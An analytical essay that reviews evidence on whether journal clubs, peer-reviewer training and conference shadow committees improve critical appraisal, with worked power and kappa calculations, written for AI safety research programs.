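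Reviews of reviews can also count the same trial more than once, because several reviews can include it. Bala and colleagues did not adjust for this overlap when they summarised the direction of the findings. Their abstract is a good exercise for a journal club, because its conclusion is more favourable than its results. They report weaker improvement in skills among postgraduates, but conclude that teaching "consistently improved" knowledge and skills at all levels.

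### Other reasons to run a club

A club can be worth running even if it doesn't improve anyone's critical appraisal. It gives people a deadline for reading, which may be why so many of Linzer's interns reported better reading habits. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a group of dermatologists near Washington who have met at one another's homes every month since 1971. One founder said that it "keeps us reading" because it is also a social event. Clubs like this are a biased sample, since those that close early rarely get written about. But Cetnar cites research linking successful clubs to compulsory attendance, food and small training programs, so people may keep coming for reasons other than the papers.

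Members can also develop shared standards. *Using the Timmer Scale to Standardize Pediatric Dentistry Residents' Scientific Appraisal Skills* describes a club whose members scored each paper on the same quality scale. Their scores varied at the start of the year and were close to the group's consensus by the end. The researchers interpret this as better appraisal, and it may be, but people who meet regularly could also learn to predict what their colleagues will say. In a safety group whose members already agree about which research matters, a club might strengthen that agreement without making it better founded. If everyone wrote down a verdict before the discussion, the group could at least see where people differed.

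New members also hear how experienced researchers argue about a paper, and learn that it's normal to say they don't understand a method. These benefits are real, but a survey can't show that members became more skilled. In the survey by Ismail and colleagues, 52 of 58 people who had attended a hospital pharmacy's club found it useful. The researchers, who included the club's moderator, didn't test anyone, but suggested that the club may be an effective way to teach people to interpret the literature.

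### How far the results apply to machine learning

Appraisal may be easier to teach in medicine than in AI safety. Many of the papers doctors learn to judge are treatment trials, which follow a common template. Researchers randomly assign patients to groups, conceal who gets which treatment, follow everyone up and compare the outcomes. A student who learns a dozen questions about this template can use them on thousands of papers. The instructor in the study by Sasannia and colleagues needed only three headings, for papers on treatment, diagnosis and prognosis.

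Machine learning papers have no single template. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models and looked for side effects, Turpin and colleagues compared ways of training a model to be open about its reasoning, and Burns and colleagues built a probe. Farquhar and colleagues responded to Burns and colleagues with both proofs and experiments. Asking about baselines is essential when reading the Turpin paper but doesn't help a reader check a proof. Knowledge of method, which medical courses teach most reliably, would therefore cover less of what a safety researcher reads. Statistics should carry over best, since a confidence interval means the same thing in both fields, along with a few general questions, such as whether the comparison was fair and whether the claim is broader than the cases tested.

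If clubs struggle to improve appraisal even when the papers follow a template, a safety group has little reason to expect better from an ordinary club. However, machine learning readers can often rerun an experiment, whereas a doctor who doubts a trial of 8,000 patients can only argue about it. Someone who suspects that Burns and colleagues' probes pick up any prominent feature can add a random word to the prompts, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and bring the result to the next meeting. Members of a medical club seldom find out whether their objections were right, which could be one reason their appraisal doesn't improve, though none of these trials tested that explanation.

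The closest evidence that doing an experiment helps comes from India. In *Simulated Randomized Controlled Trial to Learn Critical Appraisal (SiRCA)*, Basheer, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 118 medical students to two versions of a course. One group had lectures and a journal club with a checklist. The other took part in a mock trial of a "brainy pill" (a toffee) supposed to help them solve puzzles. They gave consent, watched a computer assign them to groups, and ate a toffee without knowing whether it was the pill or the placebo. They then discussed a paper in their own journal club.

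The mock-trial group averaged 68 on the Fresno test afterwards, compared with 50 for the others. The effect size was about 0.8 on the questions about appraising trials. But five earlier trials that Basheer and colleagues cite found no difference between new and traditional ways of teaching undergraduates evidence-based medicine.

One reason for caution is that the students took the test immediately, so nobody knows how much they retained. The paper also contains errors. It gives the pass rates as 17 of 57 and 5 of 61, but the mock-trial group had 61 students and the other had 57. A pass rate of 30% is also hard to reconcile with an average score of 68 if the pass mark was 65, as the paper suggests. Finally, the students had taken part in the same kind of study that the test covered. Training a probe might likewise make someone better at judging papers about probes without improving their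 judgment of proofs.

Outsiders can't rerun experiments on a company's unreleased models, and some experiments cost too much to repeat. Even a perfect rerun checks only the numbers. A group that reproduced the four-point advantage that Burns and colleagues reported would still not know whether the probe had found knowledge. Someone would have to think of the rival explanation before anyone could test it.

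The learners also differ. Hospital trainees fit journal clubs around patient care, and some of the neurology residents read the paper during the meeting or just before it. Fellows in a safety program do research full time and often need a paper's result for their own project, so their situation is more like integrated teaching. They should be more motivated than the interns, but they may also start with more skill and have less room to improve.

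A safety program could run its own trial, but one cohort would probably be too small. If 80 fellows, about the size of a MATS cohort, were split between a discussion-only club and one whose members also rerun experiments, the trial would reliably detect only an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 350 fellows, or more than four cohorts, and even more if members of the same club influence one another's scores.

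## Trials of training for peer reviewers

Several journals have run randomised trials to test whether training improves their reviewers. The reviewers in these trials read whole manuscripts and wrote open-ended critiques, which is closer to a safety researcher's work than the knowledge tests in most journal club trials. The largest trial of reviewer training is the seeded-error trial at *The BMJ*.

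### The trial at The BMJ

Schroter and colleagues considered 1,256 of the journal's reviewers for the trial, and 609 agreed to take part (the team's 2008 paper gives 607). The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They offered one group a full-day workshop on what the journal's editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial, and posted another a self-taught package based on the workshop materials, with five exercises and a CD-ROM. The control group received no training.

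All the reviewers got the same three seeded papers. They reviewed one before the training, another between two and three months after it, and the last about six months later.

| Average number of major errors found (of 9) | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1, before training | about 2.6 | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Paper 2 | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Paper 3 | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

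The participants already reviewed for a leading medical journal, but they mentioned fewer than three of the nine major errors in the first paper. They caught biased randomisation most often. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors concerning the context of a study. Readers need to know the surrounding research to notice such errors, so lessons on appraising randomised trials may not help much with them.

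On the second paper, the trained groups found on average 0.83 and 1.00 more errors than the control group. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives the standard deviation on the first paper as 1.9, so the effect size was about 0.5. Editors also rated the self-taught group's reviews 0.29 points higher than the control group's on a five-point scale, but the researchers had decided in advance that a difference under 0.4 wouldn't matter to an editor.

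The package did at least as well as the workshop, which is useful for a program with few staff. Among package users who reviewed the second paper, 86% reported doing all five exercises. The training materials are free online, according to ASAPbio, which keeps a registry of peer review experiments. However, they are about randomised trials in medicine, so a safety program would have to write its own exercises.

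### Whether the gain lasted

Schroter and colleagues write in their abstract that the benefit of training was "no longer apparent" at the final test. Both trained groups found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, but the control group improved by more, which narrowed the gap. Untrained reviewers may have learned something from writing two reviews. Or the third paper may have been easier, which could have hidden some forgetting in the trained groups. There is no way to tell, because everyone reviewed the papers in the same order.

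Both trained groups still found more errors than the control group, the self-taught group by 0.66 and the workshop group by 0.47. These differences were not significant after the researchers adjusted for scores on the first paper and for multiple comparisons. But combining the two trained groups gives an advantage of 0.55 errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.90. The gain had shrunk by about 40% and become less certain, but it had not disappeared.

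Training had a more lasting effect on the reviewers' verdicts. In the self-taught group, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the control group. Since every paper deserved rejection, the higher rejection rates could reflect either better judgment or just harsher reviewing.

Dropout could also have distorted the results. Only 418 reviewers remained in the final analysis, and *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) rates the trial as having a high risk of bias for this reason. Reviewers who stopped after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, against 2.67 for those who continued, so the results describe the better reviewers. Schroter and colleagues suspect that some people in the self-taught group dropped out because they had never used the package. If so,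 those who stayed were unusually diligent, and the trial overstates the package's benefit.

The researchers checked how sensitive the findings from the editors' ratings were to dropout. The self-taught group's advantage on the second paper would stop being significant only if the dropouts' reviews were 0.46 points worse than everyone else's. Their reviews of the first paper had been 0.13 points worse. This is reassuring, but the calculation assumes that the dropouts were equally weak in every group, and the unused packages would cast doubt on that.

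### Cochrane's review

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, published in 2023, combines ten randomised trials involving 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts. Its evidence on finding errors comes from a single trial of 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures match those for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial, so they measure the gain that remained months after training, which was below its peak.

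The results for other outcomes were weaker:

| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found (of 9) | 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.90 | 1 trial, 418 reviewers |
| Rated quality of reviews, in standard deviations | 0.13 | −0.07 to 0.33 | 1 trial, 418 reviewers |
| Change in rated quality, in standard deviations | −0.15 | −0.39 to 0.10 | 5 trials, 258 reviewers |
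| Share of checklist items that papers reported adequately, after emailed reminders to reviewers | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.06 | 2 trials, 421 manuscripts |

Cochrane rates the evidence in the first three rows as low certainty, meaning that the true effect could differ substantially from the estimate. Most of the trials were small, and their reports left out important information about their methods. In one trial that Bruce and colleagues list, the researchers assigned 150 reviewers to groups but could analyse only 22. Cochrane also doubts whether the trials measured review quality validly and reliably.

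That doubt affects how to read the table, because the same 418 reviewers appear in its first two rows. Training improved their error counts by about 0.3 standard deviations but editors' ratings by only 0.13. The rating scale also rewards things like constructive comments, which is a likelier reason for the gap than noise. Editors' ratings are noisier than error counts, and noise makes an effect look smaller, but correcting for the editors' disagreement would raise 0.13 to at most 0.16. For a program teaching critical reading, the error count is the more relevant result.

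The finding on checklist reminders is the most certain of the four, at moderate certainty, but it concerns the published papers, not the reviewers. A reminded reviewer might notice that a paper never explains its sample size and ask for an explanation, but the authors might ignore the request. The trials therefore give journals little reason to send reminders, but they do not show whether a checklist helps the person reading the paper.

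Training can teach reviewers to use a scoring scale. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) had 75 public health professors score summaries of grant proposals, after showing some of them a short video. Those who saw the video scored more accurately and agreed with one another more. Cochrane assesses what is evidently the same trial less favorably, and gives an interval for the improvement in agreement that includes zero. Knowing what each score means is also a much smaller skill than finding the flaws that should determine a paper's score.

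Cochrane's search ended in April 2022, and few trials of training seem to have been published since. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) surveys 52 experiments on peer review published through 2025. The newest one it discusses under training and guidance dates from 2023 and tested reminders. The survey leaves out conference proceedings, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work. *Improving peer review of systematic reviews* describes a more recent trial at *The BMJ* and two related journals, but that trial didn't test training. It tested whether it helps to invite a librarian or information specialist to review manuscripts alongside the usual reviewers.

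Adding an expert reviewer has a better record than training reviewers. Bruce and colleagues combined two trials at a Spanish medical journal in which editors added a statistician to the usual reviewers, and found that the final manuscripts improved by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.19 to 0.98). A research group that has to decide quickly whether to rely on a paper would probably do better to ask someone who knows the method than to send its newest member on a course. But this won't improve the newest member's reading unless the expert explains what they found.

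### How large a trial a safety program would need

A program that wanted to run its own seeded-error trial would first need a realistic guess at the effect, and Cochrane's estimate is the best available. The width of a 95% interval gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

$$SE = \frac{0.90 - 0.20}{2 \times 1.96} = 0.179$$

The standard error also depends on the standard deviation of reviewers' scores, $s$, and the number of people in each group:

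$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Two of the three groups in the *BMJ* trial received training. If people had dropped out evenly, about 279 of the 418 reviewers would be trained and 139 untrained, which gives an $s$ of 1.72 and an effect size of 0.55/1.72 = 0.32. More of the self-taught group dropped out, so the split may have been closer to equal. With 209 trained and 209 untrained reviewers, $s$ would be 1.83 and the effect size 0.30. The effect size is about 0.3 in both cases, which means that the average trained reviewer did better than about 62% of untrained ones.

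Researchers usually want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.32 requires 153 people per group and an effect of 0.30 requires 174, so a trial would need roughly 150 to 175 people per group, or 300 to 350 in total.

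Now take a cohort of 26 people, split into 13 who get the training and 13 who don't. Turning the formula round gives the smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{15.7}{13}} \approx 1.1$$

This would mean finding two more errors in the *BMJ* papers than the control group did, which is twice the self-taught group's largest gain. If the true effect were 0.3, the trial would have only about a 12% chance of a significant result. A significant result would also be misleading, because with groups this small the estimate has to reach about 0.8 to be significant. The program would then report an effect more than twice the real one, and might well expand the course because of it.

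Several changes would make a trial more practical. Researchers could test everyone before the training and adjust for starting skill, which would reduce the number of people needed by a quarter if scores on the two tests correlated at 0.5. Having each person read several papers at each test would make the scores less noisy but take more of their time. A program could also test people within two or three months of the training, when the effect in the *BMJ* trial was about 0.5. That would take around 65 people per group, but it wouldn't show whether they kept the skill.

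Even then, most programs would have to pool their results. About 14 cohorts of 26 members would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3 if they all used the same papers and scoring rules and each randomly assigned its own members. A single cohort could still contribute to such a trial and learn which errors its members miss, but it shouldn't use its own results to claim that its course does or doesn't work.

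### Whether longer training would do more

One objection to these trials is that they tested short courses on people who had been reviewing for years. *The Peer Review Process*, a review of the field, suggests that such people have ingrained habits and that early-career researchers may benefit more. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* calls for longer, more structured programs that use test manuscripts. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* suggests repeated sessions or a longer course, because the gain in the *BMJ* trial shrank.

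Schroter and colleagues propose training that is longer than a one-day workshop but shorter than a year of postgraduate study. They cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. But that research was observational, and people who choose a year of statistics probably already cared about methods, so the training may not fully explain why their reviews were better.

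The trial that comes closest to answering the objection had a disappointing result. As Boudreau describes it, Houry, Green and Callaham assigned mentors to some of 50 new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* for their first three reviews. The mentors were volunteers from the journal's top-rated 5% of reviewers. Each mentor reviewed the same manuscript as the newcomer, and the two were then supposed to discuss the newcomer's review by email or phone. Over four years, editors gave the mentored reviewers an average rating of about 3.5 out of 5 and the others about 3.4, and the mentored reviewers did not improve faster.

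These were new reviewers getting individual feedback, so the result is evidence, though weak, against the claim that earlier trials failed only because the reviewers were set in their ways. The researchers analysed 46 people, enough to detect reliably only an effect of about 0.8 or more. They excluded four people from the mentored group for not engaging with their mentors. The mentors decided how much to say, and three conversations don't amount to extended practice. Boudreau points out that editors saw each mentored newcomer's review next to one by an excellent reviewer, which could have made it look worse. The researchers also didn't count errors, the measure on which training did best at *The BMJ*.

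Two earlier trials at the same journal tested written feedback and also found no benefit. In one, 51 reviewers with low ratings received either nothing or the editor's score for each review and a standard short description of what a good review contains. In the other, with 127 reviewers, the feedback group also saw the scores of other reviews of the same manuscript and an example of an excellent review. Reviewers in both trials could learn their scores without learning which flaws they had missed.

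Boudreau offers a more basic explanation for the failures, speculating that reviewers are limited by having to judge the novelty and importance of new work, which nobody can know at the time, rather than by a lack of skill. This is persuasive for choosing among good papers but less so for critical reading, because a flaw such as a biased randomisation procedure can be found in the paper itself. Boudreau also describes the *BMJ* trial as finding no detectable improvement in review quality, and doesn't mention that trained reviewers found more errors.

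So these trials leave open whether longer practice with specific feedback works. The 18-week course that Rohmann and colleagues studied came closer to that kind of training than any of them, and editors' ratings of the students' reviews rose by half a standard deviation. But that study had no control group, and in the *BMJ* trial ratings of the untrained group's reviews also rose, by 0.17 points, or a little over 0.2 standard deviations. A trial of a longer course should have its control group write just as many reviews, without the feedback. Otherwise researchers would credit the course with what people learn simply by reviewing.

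## Practice reviewing at computer science conferences

On a shadow committee, a beginner can misjudge a paper without harming its authors. Computer science conferences have run such committees since at least 2005. Most take a few applicants, give them instructions and have them review and discuss real submissions. The software engineering conference ICSE had room for only 50 of 299 applicants in 2025. Its organisers redesigned the program for 2026 to admit everyone who qualified and to give them more practice and feedback (Kästner, Hilton and colleagues, *The ICSE 2026 Shadow PC*, 2026). Each trainee wrote six reviews over about three months, which is much more practice than reviewers got in the trial at *The BMJ*, but ICSE had no control group.

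### How the ICSE program worked

The trainees first reviewed two papers without any instructions, and the organisers expected the reviews to be poor. Teachers call this *generation before instruction*. People who have struggled with a task may understand the explanation better afterwards because they know what problem it solves. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a study of 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore who were learning about standard deviation. One group spent 40 minutes trying to invent a formula for how consistently three footballers scored before the teacher explained the standard method. None of them found a satisfactory formula, but when tested the next day, they understood the concept better than students who had heard the explanation first, and they were no worse at the calculations.

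Kapur and Roll report that the method improved understanding and the ability to solve new problems by an average of 0.36 standard deviations across 166 comparisons. Kapur developed the method, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. He and Roll acknowledge that it hasn't proved as effective for general skills. They also design their exercises so that students can tell when an answer is unsatisfactory. For example, students can see that a formula ranks an erratic footballer as the most consistent one, but a trainee who has overlooked a fatal flaw in a paper has no similar sign of the mistake until someone points it out.

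After submitting their first attempts, the trainees received a checklist, revised their reviews and explained what they had and hadn't changed. This follows the principle that feedback helps most when people can act on it soon. The checklist targets habits common among novices, such as listing problems without saying which ones matter, or criticising the authors instead of the paper. Most of its eight points concern how to argue a case. For example, a negative review should make its two or three key concerns clear, and reviewers should ask only questions whose answers could change their verdict. This is good advice for writing a review, but it doesn't help much with checking whether a paper's claims are true.

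The organisers had chosen the two papers for contrast. ICSE had already accepted one, and the other was a rejected submission to which the organisers had added more problems. Comparing examples can reveal differences that a general description of good research would not. In *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013) combined 57 experiments on this kind of teaching. Learners who compared cases did better than the other groups by about 0.5 standard deviations, and it helped if the teacher explained the principle after the comparison, as ICSE's organisers did. Including a sound paper also kept trainees from learning that the right answer is always to reject.

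In a one-hour video call, the trainees discussed the two papers in groups of five. The organisers then revealed the planted problems and showed excerpts from expert reviews as examples of possible arguments rather than correct answers. They stressed that minor problems aren't a reason to reject a paper with real merits. Next, the trainees criticised three reviews of a paper they had read: a genuine one, a shallow AI-generated one and a hostile one.

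The two papers in this exercise differed in many ways besides their flaws, so trainees may have struggled to tell which differences mattered. Using a sound and an altered version of the same paper would make the contrast clearer.

The trainees then reviewed three real submissions, which the authors had volunteered. The organisers couldn't comment individually on more than 350 reviews, so they had the trainees criticise one another's. The trainees were meant to learn by teaching, since explaining what is wrong with a review means putting the standard into words. Each review got comments from two people, and the trainee who wrote it could then revise it. Because trainees commented on reviews of papers they hadn't reviewed themselves, they could tell whether a criticism was clear and well argued but would often have missed that it was mistaken.

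After that, each trainee reviewed one more paper without help. The reviewers of each paper then had to agree on a verdict and write a joint summary. This was the least successful phase. The trainees had received some written advice on discussion but had no chance to practise it. Many discussions stalled, and the organisers wrote ten of the summaries themselves.

Finally, after ICSE announced its decisions, trainees received the official reviews of the same papers. Comparing one's own assessment with an expert's is one way to develop *evaluative judgement*, which Tai, Ajjawi and colleagues define in *Developing evaluative judgement* (2018) as the ability to judge the quality of one's own and other people's work. However, the trainees made the comparison alone, so if the official reviewers raised a problem that a trainee hadn't mentioned, nobody was there to say whether the trainee had missed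 something important or the reviewers were being fussy.

### Whether this is deliberate practice

Kästner and colleagues call their approach *deliberate practice*, a term from research on how musicians become experts. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, define it strictly. A qualified teacher sets a goal for an individual learner and chooses an exercise to reach it. The learner makes repeated attempts, with immediate feedback on each. Ericsson and Harwell distinguish this from *purposeful practice*, which is individual practice without such a teacher.

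By that definition, the ICSE program doesn't count as deliberate practice. Most of the individual feedback came from other beginners, and the official reviews arrived only at the end. A violinist can also hear a wrong note immediately, whereas a reviewer usually can't tell when their own objection is wrong. The success of deliberate practice in music is therefore weak evidence that six practice reviews will improve anyone's judgment.

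Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in performance deliberate practice explains, even in music, chess and sport. Ericsson and Harwell reanalysed a study that had attributed 14% of the variation to practice, and raised the figure to 29% by excluding data that didn't meet their criteria. The critical review *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* concludes that practice is important but usually explains less than half of the variation. Both sides are trying to explain why some performers are better than others, not how much a given course helps.

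The organisers could have used the planted problems to measure learning, because for these they knew what a careful reader should find. They had more than 65 reviews of each paper. Counting the planted problems caught in those reviews, as Schroter and colleagues did at *The BMJ*, would have shown how well the trainees read at the start. Repeating the count with a second pair of papers at the end would have shown whether they improved. Kästner and colleagues report no such count.

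Of the 183 people who started the program, 102 finished. The largest group of dropouts, 40 people, left without completing the first two reviews. Only 35 trainees answered the survey afterwards. Of these, 34 (97%) would recommend the program, which is fewer than one in five of those who started. Among the 24 authors who sent comments, 67% found the reviews helpful. These are encouraging signs that people valued the program, but the only evidence on the trainees' judgment is a comparison of their verdicts with ICSE's.

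### Agreement with the official committee

Kästner and colleagues report the verdicts on 116 papers. "Major revision" means that the authors may submit an improved version to the same reviewers.

| Trainees' verdict | ICSE accepted | ICSE asked for major revision | ICSE rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 2 | 1 | 13 | 16 |
| Major revision | 1 | 5 | 17 | 23 |
| Reject | 6 | 6 | 65 | 77 |
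| Total | 9 | 12 | 95 | 116 |

The two committees gave the same verdict on 2 + 5 + 65 = 72 papers, or 62%. That sounds respectable, but both rejected most papers and so would often have agreed by chance. If the trainees had handed out their 16 acceptances, 23 revisions and 77 rejections at random, the expected agreement would have been

$$p_e = \frac{16 \times 9 + 23 \times 12 + 77 \times 95}{116^2} \approx 0.575$$

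Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.621 - 0.575}{1 - 0.575} \approx 0.11$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.32, so the trainees' verdicts may have been no closer to ICSE's than random ones.

Kästner and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion, writing that the trainees "reliably identified weak submissions" because they rejected 65 of the 95 papers that ICSE rejected (68%). But the trainees rejected 66% of all the papers, so they would have matched about 66% of ICSE's rejections by choosing at random. They also rejected 12 of the 21 papers that ICSE didn't reject (57%). The difference between 68% and 57% is a sign of discernment, but it could easily be luck with only 21 papers in the second group. The trainees showed no sign of discernment on the nine papers that ICSE accepted outright, rejecting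 six of them (67%).

### How far official committees agree with each other

Experienced reviewers also disagree, so their level of agreement is a useful benchmark for interpreting a low kappa. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the 2014 results, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 results. Both papers include enough data to calculate kappa. The NeurIPS committees could only accept or reject, so the table also gives the ICSE result with acceptances and major revisions combined.

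| Committees compared | Papers | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSE 2026, trainees and official (three verdicts) | 116 | 62% | 57% | 0.11 |
| ICSE 2026, trainees and official (reject or not) | 116 | 64% | 60% | 0.08 |
| NeurIPS 2014, two official committees | 166 | 74% | 61% | 0.33 |
| NeurIPS 2021, two official committees | 882 | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |

The 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement because it includes, as agreements, 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, kappa falls to 0.31. In both years, one committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite unanimous verdicts on 24 papers.

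More recent evidence is indirect. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public review scores that two committees reviewing the same ICLR papers would have disagreed on 20–25% of them between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The method somewhat understated the disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 NeurIPS result.

If NeurIPS is a fair guide, a second committee of experienced reviewers might have agreed with ICSE's committee at a kappa of about 0.3. The trainees' agreement was probably lower, and inexperience is only one possible reason. Unlike ICSE's reviewers, they couldn't ask the authors questions. They also requested major revisions nearly twice as often as ICSE did, perhaps because they wouldn't have to review the new versions. Finally, they let 39 papers through while ICSE let through only 21, so their kappa on whether to reject a paper could not have exceeded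 about 0.6 even if they had ranked the papers exactly as ICSE did.

A conference's decision on a paper reflects reviewers' opinions about novelty and importance as well as whether the evidence supports the claims. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. The scores correlated significantly with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. This suggests the reviewers were better at recognising weak work than at picking out the best, though citations are a poor measure of soundness.

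Trainees can therefore learn more from experts' reasons than from their verdicts. Both committees' reviews are public for the papers that NeurIPS accepted in the 2021 experiment. A reading group could review one of these papers and then compare its criticisms with both sets. If both committees independently noticed a problem that the group missed, the problem is probably real. If only one did, the group could go back to the paper and decide whether the criticism is correct. The papers are several years old, but they are still useful for practice in spotting problems such as missing baselines.

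### Novices whose reviews count

Some conferences let beginners take part in real decisions. The International Conference on Mining Software Repositories (MSR) ran a shadow committee in 2021 and 2022, then began admitting trainees to its official committee. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) describes the scheme as an effective way to add reviewers.

Most MSR papers in 2025 had two regular reviewers and one junior reviewer, according to *Blended PC Peer Review Model* (Tantithamthavorn, Novielli and colleagues, 2025). Authors who didn't know which reviews were junior rated 70% of the junior reviews as good or better, compared with 59% of the regular ones. They rated only 43 junior and 65 regular reviews, so the difference could be due to chance. The organisers had also chosen the junior reviewers from more than twice as many applicants as they accepted,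 favouring those near the end of their PhDs, and assigned each of them only one paper.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried a more careful way of selecting reviewers in 2020, described in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities. Each of the 134 who completed the trial reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers. The researchers removed the scores and judged the text of each review, with help from the papers' authors and an outside expert. They invited the 52 people who wrote the strongest reviews to review for the conference, and all accepted.

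These novices then had a senior researcher to consult, and they got examples of how to lead a discussion and more reminders than other reviewers. The organisers also asked them to fix problems that were common in their first drafts, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper. Mentoring all 52 took about half as much work as a single senior reviewer does for the conference.

The senior reviewers, who didn't know which reviewers were in the experiment, rated the reviews on a three-point scale. They gave the top rating, "exceeded expectations", to 30% of the novices' reviews and 14% of the other reviews, according to *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, the researchers' own summary. The novices' reviews were also about two-thirds longer, and the novices were more likely to update their reviews after reading the authors' replies.

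Selection, rather than mentoring, could account for the whole result, because everyone who received mentoring had already written one of the best trial reviews. The novices' average rating was 2.26 and the other reviewers' was 2.08, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. If the quality of the trial reviews followed a bell curve, the best 52 of 134 would average about one standard deviation above the group as a whole. Some of that would have been luck, but if the correlation between the quality of a person's first and second reviews was only 0.4, the chosen novices would still have been 0.4 standard deviations above the average volunteer at ICML without any mentoring. This assumes that the volunteers as a whole were about as good as regular reviewers, which nobody tested.

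The organisers would have had to mentor a randomly chosen half of the 52 to separate the two effects. Even then, with so few people, they could have reliably detected only a large benefit. The randomised trial of mentoring at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* found no improvement, which is another reason not to assume that mentoring explains ICML's result.

The novices had other advantages. They reviewed three papers each, while other reviewers averaged 5.4, and the papers they were assigned matched their expertise more closely. Stelmakh and colleagues also cite NeurIPS data suggesting that people put more effort into their first reviews for a big conference. The senior reviewers may also have been impressed by length, since nobody had defined quality for them. ICML's result is good evidence that a trial review can help find capable novices, but it provides little evidence about how to train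 them.

ICLR set up a larger mentoring scheme in 2022. It matched about 300 new reviewers with 30 experienced mentors and gave each newcomer one paper, a template, a checklist, and examples of good and bad reviews. The newcomers drafted a review in ten days, then had about ten more to improve it with their mentor, who decided whether it was good enough to use. About 220 of them joined the conference's regular reviewers. Their reviews averaged 859 words, compared with 501 for regular reviewers, who had more papers to read. In a survey with 130 replies, more than 93% of the newcomers said the scheme was useful.

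However, the organisers didn't expect mentors to read the papers, so a mentor could say that a review was vague, rude or badly organised, but usually couldn't tell that the reviewer had misunderstood the experiment. Newcomers probably learned more about writing reviews than about judging evidence. A mentor with little time would teach critical reading better by having every learner review the same paper, and would need to read only that one.

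A teacher who knows the material can give feedback on accuracy. *Scaffolding Research Projects in Theory of Computing Courses* (Dougherty, 2024) describes a mock conference in which 33 undergraduates wrote papers and anonymously reviewed one another's drafts. Dougherty graded the reviews mainly on whether their comments were accurate and complete. The papers made good practice material because some contained incorrect proofs written in such professional language that only a close reading would reveal the errors. But Dougherty found the grading load immense, and he didn't measure whether students became better reviewers.

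### Whether novices are too harsh

The scores from these conferences don't support the common claim among researchers that junior reviewers are too critical. ICSE's organisers designed their training partly to prevent overly critical reviews.

| Conference | Novice or junior reviewers | Experienced reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020, average first score (1 to 6) | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| MSR 2025, average score | 2.18 | 2.26 |
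| ICSE 2026, share of papers rejected | 66% | 82% |

The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance. At ICML, another group of mostly early-career reviewers, who had nominated themselves, gave an average score of 3.35, significantly more generous than the experienced reviewers' average. Kästner and colleagues describe the ICSE trainees as conservative about accepting papers, but the trainees accepted 16 papers and ICSE accepted only nine.

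This evidence is inconclusive because the ICML novices had passed a selection process and the ICSE trainees had just been told to be positive. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that harshness could also appear in the text of a review without affecting its score. But a program that assumes its learners are too negative and urges them to be kinder may lead them to accept more bad papers.

Novices' verdicts can also depend on what they have heard about a paper. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, tested this with the ICML volunteers during their trial reviews. About half of the volunteers, chosen at random, saw a note on the first page saying that NeurIPS had rejected an earlier version. This group scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the others did, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.30. Of four specific criteria, the note had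 the largest effect on ratings of the paper's quality and the smallest on originality. It did not change how confident the reviewers said they were.

A previous rejection is weak evidence against a paper, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed. Lowering the score a little because of it isn't irrational, but the reviewers could read the whole paper and judge it directly. The experiment included no experienced reviewers, and they may be just as easily swayed.

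Learners in a safety program usually know which laboratory a paper came from and what their mentor thinks of it before they open it. An organiser could remove the authors' names and collect scores before the discussion. To test whether reputation affects the group's judgment, the organiser could show the names to a random half of the group and compare the two halves' scores. A single group would need to do this with many papers to get a clear answer.

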